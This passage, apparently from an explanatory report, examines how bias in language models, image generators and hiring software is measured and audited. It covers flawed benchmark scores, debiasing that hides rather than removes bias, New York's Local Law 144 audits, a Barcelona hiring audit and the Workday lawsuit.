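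Small changes to the entries can also affect the scores. One research team had shortened "fried-chicken", which its list associated with African Americans, to "chicken". When Husse and Spitz restored the full forms of this and other compound entries, two of the scores for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, changed sign, which they attribute to the restored entries.

Husse and Spitz reran four tests that adapt WEAT to models whose numbers for a word depend on the sentence around it. They found that the original program for one test had looked up the numbers for characters instead of words. A second team had reused the code, including the mistake. When Husse and Spitz corrected it, that team's career-and-family score for a model called ELMo rose from −0.10 to 1.41. A reader of the original result would have concluded that ELMo had no such bias.

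Reasonable choices of method can have effects just as large. To compare how BERT associates white men and Black women with certain traits, a researcher can use the numbers the model produces for the whole sentence or only those for the word of interest. The score was −0.53 with the sentence and 1.49 with the word. With the same model and word lists, one result suggests a strong stereotype and the other its opposite.

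This is clear evidence of noise, but some of it can be removed. The published results agreed with one another better after Husse and Spitz corrected the coding errors. Researchers could deal with much of the rest by agreeing on a method in advance, or by reporting scores from several methods so that readers can see how far they differ.

### Lowering the score without removing the bias

Once a bias score exists, developers can try to improve it directly. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias as the difference between its closeness to "he" and its closeness to "she". They then adjusted the numbers representing every word that should be neutral until this difference disappeared.

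In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested what gender bias remained in word embeddings after debiasing. The table gives an invented example in which each word has only two numbers. The first measures how far the word leans towards "she" (positive) or "he" (negative), and the second measures how often it appears in text about caring for or serving people.

| Word | "She" or "he", before | "She" or "he", after | Caring and serving, before and after |
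|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Receptionist | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Captain | −0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Engineer | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

After the adjustment, the bias score is perfect. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer", so a program can use the second column to sort the words into the same two groups as before.

The real embeddings behaved the same way. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 that had leaned most towards women, and had a program divide them into two clusters without telling it which group each word came from. The clusters matched the original leanings for 99.9% of the words before the adjustment and 92.5% after it, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

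Gonen and Goldberg (2019) trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it predict the gender of 4,000 others. It was right 98.3% of the time with the original word embeddings and 88.9% with embeddings adjusted to reduce gender bias. With a second method, which tries to keep gender separate from the rest of a word's meaning while the embeddings are being learned, the classifier was right 96.5% of the time.

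The experiment shows that the score measured one sign of the bias and that developers had removed only that sign. It does not show that all the remaining information is harmful. The words that leaned most towards women included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and most people would want a model to connect those with women. The study also did not test the embeddings in a real application. Gonen and Goldberg argue that hiring software could still learn to favour men by using other gendered words. Amazon's developers had the same worry after they neutralised the word "women's".

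Bias scores can also improve because a model gets worse. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a survey in which methods that improved scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs sometimes also changed how well the model handled language. A model that gets worse at this will choose more randomly, and its score will move towards the ideal of 50%.

### Whether the scores predict what a model does

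A noisy or indirect score might still be useful if models with worse scores did more harm. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) tested this for WEAT by comparing embeddings' scores with the gaps in error rates between groups when software used those embeddings for practical tasks. Worse scores went with larger gaps only in very restricted settings. In many cases there was no relationship, or the embeddings with worse scores gave fairer results.

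One reason may be that the score and the task tested different things. There is little reason to expect a score based on the names of flowers and musicians to match results on a task about nurses and engineers. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with word lists taken from the tasks. WEAT then predicted bias fairly well in software that identifies whom a pronoun refers to, but it still predicted little or nothing about bias in detecting hate speech. Even when WEAT was 0, the pronoun software was more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on others, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

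*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that using matching datasets can also make a bias score look more useful than it is. An earlier study had reported a strong link between a model's internal score and its bias in use, but had calculated both from the same dataset. When the internal score came from a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in the model's behaviour. Developers usually don't know exactly what text a model will process, so the weaker result is probably closer to ordinary use.

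These studies mostly concern older models. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared seven instruction-following models on three short tests of gender stereotypes about jobs and three longer writing tasks (children's bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English). The model that looked least biased on a short test was also the least biased on a longer task about one time in seven, which is the rate expected by chance with seven models.

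The study covers only gender and occupation, and seven models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. But many benchmark users want to choose the least biased model, and in this study the short tests were no better for that than choosing at random.

*This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 90 bias tests from 77 papers. Sixty-one of the tests (68%) examined only the general model, not a product or task that used it. For 22% of the tests, the reviewers could not tell how an ideal model should behave.

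One bias test has a model fill the blank in "People who came from ___ are pirates" and treats a preference for particular countries as ethnic bias. A model that chooses Somalia over Austria may have learned a prejudice about Somalis, but it may also have learned that Austria has no coast. The test needs an argument about which countries a fair model would choose, and how often.

Two tests of the same skill may measure different harms. In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) sorted 43 bias measures by the harm each one captures. Some tests of whether software understands pronouns measure whether it works equally well for men and women, while others measure whether it links each gender to stereotypical jobs. A developer could fix one of these problems and truthfully report a better "gender bias" score without addressing the other.

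van der Wal (2026), in *Taking a Step Back*, proposes treating a model's bias as psychologists treat a trait such as anxiety. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so psychologists infer it from many answers and then test the questionnaire itself. They check whether a person gets a similar result a week later, whether two questionnaires about anxiety agree, and whether the result differs from a measure of something else, such as intelligence. Bias benchmarks could face the same checks, and the studies above suggest that many would fail.

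Van der Wal writes that people often treat benchmark scores as the truth. Google reported CrowS-Pairs scores of 45.82 for the smaller Gemma 1.0 model and 51.33 for the larger one. On BBQ, which tests for stereotypes in answers to questions, the scores were 62.58 and 92.54. Google stated that its results were within acceptable limits, but van der Wal objects that it did not explain what the numbers represented or how it had chosen the limits. By the original definition of CrowS-Pairs, the larger model's score is indistinguishable from random choice. Readers can't tell from the published information whether a higher BBQ score is better.

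### Totals that hide differences between languages

A single total score can also combine results that point in different directions. In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) tested six models on 12,000 items made from Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. Sun translated only the search terms, so people had written the posts in their own language. Sun used a post only if three native speakers agreed on the stereotype in it.

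Each test item has a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped version of a sentence, such as one with a male engineer and one with a female engineer. The Spanish word for "engineer" indicates the person's sex, so the test hides both the person and the job, and the model chooses between complete person-and-job pairs. If only one were hidden, the model could choose based on grammar alone.

Every model answered each item ten times. An even split scores 0, and ten identical answers score 1. The table shows the average scores of the six models.

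| Language | Gender | Race | Religion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.257 | 0.250 |
| French | 0.250 | 0.285 | 0.317 | 0.284 |
| Spanish | 0.310 | 0.305 | 0.330 | 0.315 |
| German | 0.285 | 0.323 | 0.350 | 0.319 |

The averages for Spanish and German are almost the same, but the Spanish score is higher for gender and the German scores are higher for race and religion. A company that looked only at the averages would think the two languages needed the same checks.

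Sun makes clear that the score does not show whether a model prefers stereotypes. A model scores 0.6 whether it gives eight stereotyped answers out of ten or eight counter-stereotyped ones. A model that chose by tossing a coin would average 0.246, because ten tosses seldom split evenly. The English results are therefore almost exactly what coin tosses would produce.

GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly scored below the coin-toss level, which may reflect unusual fairness or something else. For example, a model that always chose the first option would score 0 if each answer came first exactly half the time, even though it made no judgement about stereotypes.

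The comparison between languages is limited too, because the posts differ in topic and wording. The German posts may just have had more obvious answers. All six models are also well behind current ones. The study is better evidence about how averages hide patterns than about which language or model is most biased.

### Counting women in pictures

Tools for images usually measure how often different groups of people appear. To test an image generator, a researcher generates several hundred pictures of "a person" or "a doctor" and runs a classifier that labels each face as a woman or a man. The researcher then compares the share of women with a target, often 50%. A race classifier works the same way but assigns each face to one of a fixed list of groups, so it can confuse one group with another in more ways.

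Software can take a frame from a film every second or so, find the faces and count how often each group appears. Checking more frames doesn't necessarily make the count more accurate, because a program that mistakes an actress for a man may do so in every scene she is in.

Teo and colleagues tested their correction for classifier errors, which uses the formula given earlier, on pictures that people had also labelled by hand. The pictures came from StyleGAN2, which generates realistic faces, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text descriptions.

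| Pictures | Women, according to people | Women, according to the classifier | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, classifier with 97% accuracy | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2, classifier with 86% accuracy | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, "one person" | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a human being" | 26.2% | 27.7% | 26.3% |
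| Stable Diffusion, "a person" | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

In the second row, nearly two thirds of the faces were women's, but the less accurate classifier labeled only about half of them that way. In every row except the last, the classifier's estimate was closer to 50% than the true share, so the generators looked fairer than they were.

The correction removed most of the error. It used the classifiers' accuracy, which Teo and colleagues had measured on real photographs of celebrities. These accuracy figures worked well for the generated faces, perhaps because StyleGAN2 had been trained on the same collection of photographs. They might work less well for drawings, crowds or people in poor light.

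Some earlier claims of progress now look doubtful. Papers on three methods for making generators fairer reported relative improvements of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, all smaller than the 4.98% error that Teo and colleagues found with their best classifier for StyleGAN2. The improvements may still be real, because a classifier that makes the same mistakes before and after a change can still detect the change. At the best classifier's accuracies, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of women would be measured as 9.3 points. But if the classifier were one point less accurate on women in the new pictures, that alone would lower the measured share by about 0.6 points, enough to hide or imitate a small improvement.

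In the Stable Diffusion rows, the wording of the prompt was a larger source of noise than the classifier. Changing "an individual" to "a person" raised the true share of women from 18.6% to 54.8%, although the two phrases mean almost the same thing. The classifier's errors in those rows were less than two percentage points. A tester who tried only "a person" would have called the generator balanced, and correcting the classifier would not have changed that conclusion.

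### The dispute over categories

Some critics object to using a gender classifier even when its count is accurate. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) examine this objection in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, a study of image tagging, in which software attaches words such as "doctor" or "street" to a picture. Labeling every face as a man or a woman relies on the assumptions that a person's gender is visible and that there are only two genders. Katzman and colleagues call the resulting harm "reifying", or treating a category that people created, and still argue about, as a fixed fact of nature.

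The program also assigns people a gender, usually without their input. It may label a trans woman a man, and it has no label for someone who is non-binary. A claimed accuracy of 97% does not resolve this problem, because it normally measures how often the program's labels match those of people who also judged by appearance.

The objection is weaker for computer-generated faces than for films. A generated face does not depict a real person, so a classifier cannot misgender anyone, and the only question is how viewers will see the face. Film actors are real people who could say how they describe themselves. But even a count of generated faces leaves out non-binary people, and publishing it may strengthen the belief that appearance determines a person's gender.

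Defenders of counting reply that nobody can prove exclusion without categories. Someone had to label Stable Diffusion's faces to show that fewer than one in five "individuals" was a woman. Katzman and colleagues also treat the failure to name a group as a harm, which they call erasure. In their example, software tags a picture of suffragists on a march with "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are correct but leave out why the women were marching.

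Both arguments are sound, and they lead to different rules for different uses. Counting faces in a thousand generated pictures and publishing only the total does much less harm to any individual than attaching a label to a named person's photograph. A researcher can also state that the labels describe how people look to others, and include a category for faces that viewers find hard to classify. These steps would reduce the harm, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks software should never infer gender or race from a face.

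The classifier's errors can repeat the harm more directly. If a film gives white women and Black women equal screen time, but the program recognises 98% of the white women as women and only 80% of the Black women, it will underestimate how often Black women appear. If it tends to mistake women with short hair for men, a studio could raise its score for representing women by casting only women with long hair, so the score would reward a stereotype it was meant to help remove.

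Katzman and colleagues cite research that found image software performs unevenly across races, ages and genders, so it is plausible that counts made with such software are more accurate for some groups than others. Showing this for a particular count would require checking it, group by group, against labels from another source, preferably the people in the pictures. Teo and colleagues' evidence doesn't settle the question, because they measured accuracy separately for women and men but not for, say, Black women and white women.

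### Fairness aims that conflict

Reducing one representational harm can increase another, so a better measure would not end these disputes. The simplest way to avoid treating gender or race as something visible is to delete all tags for groups. But that also stops people from finding pictures of those groups, and a picture of a suffragist march would be described without mentioning the suffragists.

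The same conflict arises with objects. A developer might delete the tag "menorah", for the candelabrum used in Jewish worship, because the software might attach it to the wrong pictures and cause offence. If tags for Christian objects remain, the software then leaves out Judaism.

Removing harmful pictures can also harm a group, just as a text detector can by deleting gay readers' comments. When the website Tumblr banned "adult content", it also removed posts from queer communities. This case of a protective tool harming a group is better documented than those in most of the benchmark studies.

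Making image tags match across groups can also cause problems. Some software tends to tag pictures of men with their professions and pictures of women with their appearance. Even if every tag is correct, this pattern supports a stereotype, so a developer might try to equalise the tags. But Katzman and colleagues warn that forcing the tags for Black and white football players to match could hide real differences in the players' experiences.

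"Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms: A Look at Image Tagging" sorts the existing methods of measuring bias into five types, such as looking for forbidden tags, comparing accuracy between groups and changing one detail of a picture to see whether the tags change. Each type can measure any of the four harms the paper describes, which are reifying, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing a group. The choice of method therefore does not reveal which harm a researcher has in mind. Two teams could compare accuracy between men and women, publish similar tables and disagree completely about what would count as an improvement.

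Katzman and colleagues suggest starting with the people who will use the tags. A social media company may reasonably remove some tags to avoid insulting anyone. A developer whose software describes pictures for blind users might keep them and accept some mistakes, because those users can't look at the picture to see what the software left out.

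## How bias audits and measuring tools are used in practice

A bias measure can help only if someone runs it on relevant data and the right people see the result. Bias audits compare a decision tool's outcomes across groups. Their defenders accept that the measures are imperfect but argue that publishing even a flawed number gives outsiders something to object to. New York City has tested that idea on hiring software since Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023.

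### What New York's law requires

In New York City, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by each combination of the two, but not by age or disability.

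Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits* that the audit method depends on the type of tool. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the overall median.

The median may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The published ratio for women is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, 130 men and 70 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

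The law also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. The combined total can hide one employer's poor ratio, just as totals hid gaps in individual jobs in pymetrics' records. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit included.

If there is too little real data, the auditor may use "test data" instead, as in 16% of the reports. In some audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so these audits provide no information about the real tool.

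The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same model does not. Someone who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, is exempt or has no such tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) is named after this problem.

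### What employers published

For that study, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Nobody knows how many employers the law covers, so the 5% is a share of the sample rather than of covered employers. Most of the sampled employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for shops or warehouses.

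The researchers also wrote to the employers and got 26 replies. Twenty-three employers said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, which is a legal way to avoid an audit.

The study's other well-known figure is that 96% of published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. This can't be right as a share of audits, because there were only 18 reports, 13 of them unique, and no whole number out of 13 or 18 comes to 96%. The researchers counted nine of 386 individual ratios below 0.8, so about 98% were 0.8 or higher.

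Most ratios can pass even if many audits found a gap. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial groups and every combination of sex and race has 23 ratios. If every such audit had exactly one ratio below 0.8, 96% of the ratios would pass, but every audit would have found a gap.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published up to November 2024 and found 116 of them in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, where some groups are small and chance has more effect. None came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

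Employers may be more likely to publish a bias audit if the results are good. If 50 of 100 audits found a problem, and employers published five of those and 45 of the others, 90% of the published audits would report no problem.

Employers have a reason to withhold audits. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for withholding one at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiff. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. People in the industry also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

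This is good evidence that some employers withhold bad results, but it doesn't establish how many do. The 53% figure shows that many audits with a low ratio are still made public.

Applicants often decline to give their race or sex, and auditors leave these people out of the calculation. In 83% of the audits, some applicants were missing for this reason. To see the possible effect, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 Black applicants and half of everyone else, so the ratio of the two selection rates is 1.0. If another 30 Black applicants did not give their race and were all rejected, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 50 out of 130, or 38%, and the ratio would be 0.77.

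Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for each ratio and found that 70% of them could be below 0.8. It is unlikely that all the missing people belong to one group, and the share falls to 28% if they are distributed across groups in the same way as the other applicants. Both percentages describe what the audits can't rule out and shouldn't be read as estimates of discrimination.

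### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

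The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, including some about the auditors' independence and the data they had used. All 32 companies came from lists of published audits that researchers and campaigners had compiled, so this review could not have found any employer that had withheld its audit.

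The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look into why it received so few complaints or to commit to a full investigation of the 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells audits under this law and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings.

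Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive investigations, because the department has a new commissioner, more staff and a new research division, and has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities.

### An audit of a whole hiring process in Barcelona

An audit can also follow candidates through every stage of hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) does this for Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each linking one candidate to one vacancy.

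The service uses TalentClue, a commercial platform, for only one part of a process that people otherwise control. An employer sends the service a vacancy, and a staff member turns it into search terms and enters them into TalentClue, which returns a list of candidates. The staff member then picks a shortlist for the employer.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists showed larger gaps in some types of job.

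| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men in low-paid and part-time work but worse in other work. The vacancies matched to women also offered a minimum salary €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men, and a similar gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors.

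Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Their complete absence suggests that a rule excluded them, perhaps in the searches or in the data preparation, but Galdón-Clavell could not find out which. An audit under New York's law would have missed this because the law does not cover age.

TalentClue's owner did not tell the employment service how the platform matches and ranks candidates, how much weight it gives each factor or whether anyone had tested it for bias. The platform lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but the service does not record when they do so, what search terms they use or which candidates the platform leaves out. So neither the service nor the auditor could tell whether a gap came from the software, the staff or the mix of candidates. The records also lacked candidates' skills and experience,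 which might explain some of the gaps.

Galdón-Clavell's claim that an audit of the New York kind would have cleared the service is doubtful. It relies on the totals for men and women being almost equal, but those totals compare who registered with who was hired, while a New York audit of the shortlisting step would compare selection rates. In 2017 about 18% of candidates made a shortlist, and men's rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than women's. If there were similar numbers of men and women, the rates were roughly 21% and 15%, a ratio of about 0.7, which would have failed the four-fifths rule. The hiring figures are also less certain than the shortlist figures, because the service did not systematically collect results from employers.

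By 2022 the gap had narrowed to 1.3 points, while the overall shortlisting rate had fallen to about 9%. If both sexes' rates had halved, the gap would still have been more than three points, so the fall in shortlisting explains only part of the improvement. Galdón-Clavell concludes that services like this need continuous monitoring as well as occasional audits. That is reasonable when results change this much, though Galdón-Clavell's employer, Eticas, is an auditing company that could benefit from the advice.

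The European Union's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk and will require risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release. In 2026 the EU postponed the deadline for these duties to 2 December 2027.

### Why developers reject public bias tests

The people who test AI products for bias inside companies often can't use the tests that researchers publish. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of them for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*. Six worked at large technology companies, and the others at start-ups, a non-profit and large companies in other industries. They worked on products that use language models, such as chatbots and search engines.

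The interviewees knew of public tools such as CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and Llama Guard, but no tool had more than two users among them. Five people said they had found no public tool useful enough for their work. Their reasons included:

- **Poor validity.** Some tests did not define what they measured or contained mislabelled items. One person looked through a dataset meant to test for gender bias and found that many examples only contained words about gender. Researchers have documented similar flaws in the best-known stereotype benchmarks.
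- **Poor fit.** All 12 had rejected tools that were too general for their product. A test based on casual conversation may miss the problems of an assistant that people use at work.
- **Leaked questions.** Six were uneasy about using public benchmarks at all, because a model may have seen the questions in training and learned the answers.
- **Unclear results.** One person described ending up with a number and not knowing at what point it should cause concern.

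Some interviewees gave low priority to measuring harms that they did not know how to fix. This makes sense for a busy team, but a company may then know least about the problems that are hardest to solve. No interviewee had rejected a tool because its scores were unstable, even though researchers have repeatedly found this fault. Harvey and colleagues suggest that interviewees rejected the tools for other reasons before checking whether the scores were stable.

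Many of the interviewees built their own tests from company data. These tests may suit the product better, but outsiders usually can't see them, so a company can report that it tests for bias without anyone outside it being able to judge how well.

Twelve interviews can reveal what kinds of problem exist but not how common they are, as Harvey and colleagues acknowledge. Few of the people they approached agreed to take part, and those who did may have been unusually frustrated or unusually interested in measurement. All the participants were in North America or Europe, and the interviews took place in mid-2024, so newer tools may have solved some of the problems. The interviews also can't show whether the tests that companies build for themselves are any better.

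Harvey and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar mismatch in tools for allocative harm. These include fairness toolkits, code packages that calculate measures such as the impact ratio or the gap in false positive rates. Developers can easily end up treating a toolkit as a checklist. Because fairness measures usually conflict, a developer who runs all of them will probably find at least one that looks good. The software cannot determine which measure matters for the people affected.

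### The Workday lawsuit

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells recruitment software, in 2023, alleging that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that used Workday's software and been rejected every time. Four other people over 40 joined the suit, saying they had applied for hundreds of jobs and been turned down almost every time.

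The case concerns two products. One compares an applicant's skills with the job advertisement and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The other allegedly learns which applicants an employer dislikes and recommends fewer people like them. The plaintiffs say it includes pymetrics' models. Workday says it only connects employers to other companies' AI, that employers can turn off Workday's own AI features and that its software does not make hiring decisions.

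No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". According to her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the plaintiffs only had to make a plausible case at this stage, and the only direct effect was that other applicants would get a notice inviting them to join. Workday can ask the court to break up the group once both sides have gathered more evidence.

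In June 2026, Judge Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to Workday even when the applicants and jobs were outside the state (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also allowed a claim to proceed that Workday's software can screen out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

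After that ruling, Workday said that it "rigorously" tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. In May 2026, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler had denied the plaintiffs' request to see the test data. She held that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The protection also covers the testing code and the results, according to the law firm Houston Harbaugh.

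Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that under the company's contracts, employers own this data. The plaintiffs may therefore have to get records from many employers to calculate an impact ratio.

The privilege ruling does not show that the tests found bias. Companies have good reasons to want confidential legal advice, and some might not test at all if they had to give the results to an opponent. But if a company can cite its testing in public while keeping the results secret, outsiders have no figures to dispute.

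### Federal policy on unequal outcomes

The Workday case and New York's audits both concern disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without a good enough reason. The plaintiffs do not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact.

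The order instructs agencies but does not repeal any law, so people can still sue. Lin let the age claim go forward as a group case about three weeks after the order. Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports that she again allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed in March 2026.

The order still weakens New York's law, which relies partly on fear of federal action to make employers fix or abandon tools with poor ratios. Private lawsuits can replace some of that pressure, but applicants have fewer resources than an agency and may not know that an employer used AI.

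### Whether published numbers let outsiders object

The New York audits give some support to the case for publication. Without the published audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not have found the random test data, and the Comptroller could not have shown that the city had missed 17 possible violations, though both findings came from organisations with staff and time.

The law was also supposed to help job seekers avoid employers whose tools had poor results. But trained students often failed to find an audit in half an hour, after clicking through nearly 20 pages on average. None of the reports they found explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

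Publishing an audit can also mislead readers. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. A reader who trusted that claim would be less likely to object than one who had seen no audit.

The Barcelona audit suggests that access to records is more useful than a published ratio. Galdón-Clavell could choose which groups, jobs and years to compare, while a reader of a New York audit has only the comparisons the auditor made. But this access depended on the employment service's cooperation, and a company that expects a bad result is less likely to cooperate.

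Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public register that keeps old versions available. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy. A register would solve these problems, but it would not show which employers had failed to file an audit. To identify them, the city would also have to require every employer that uses hiring software to submit either an audit or a reason why the law does not apply.
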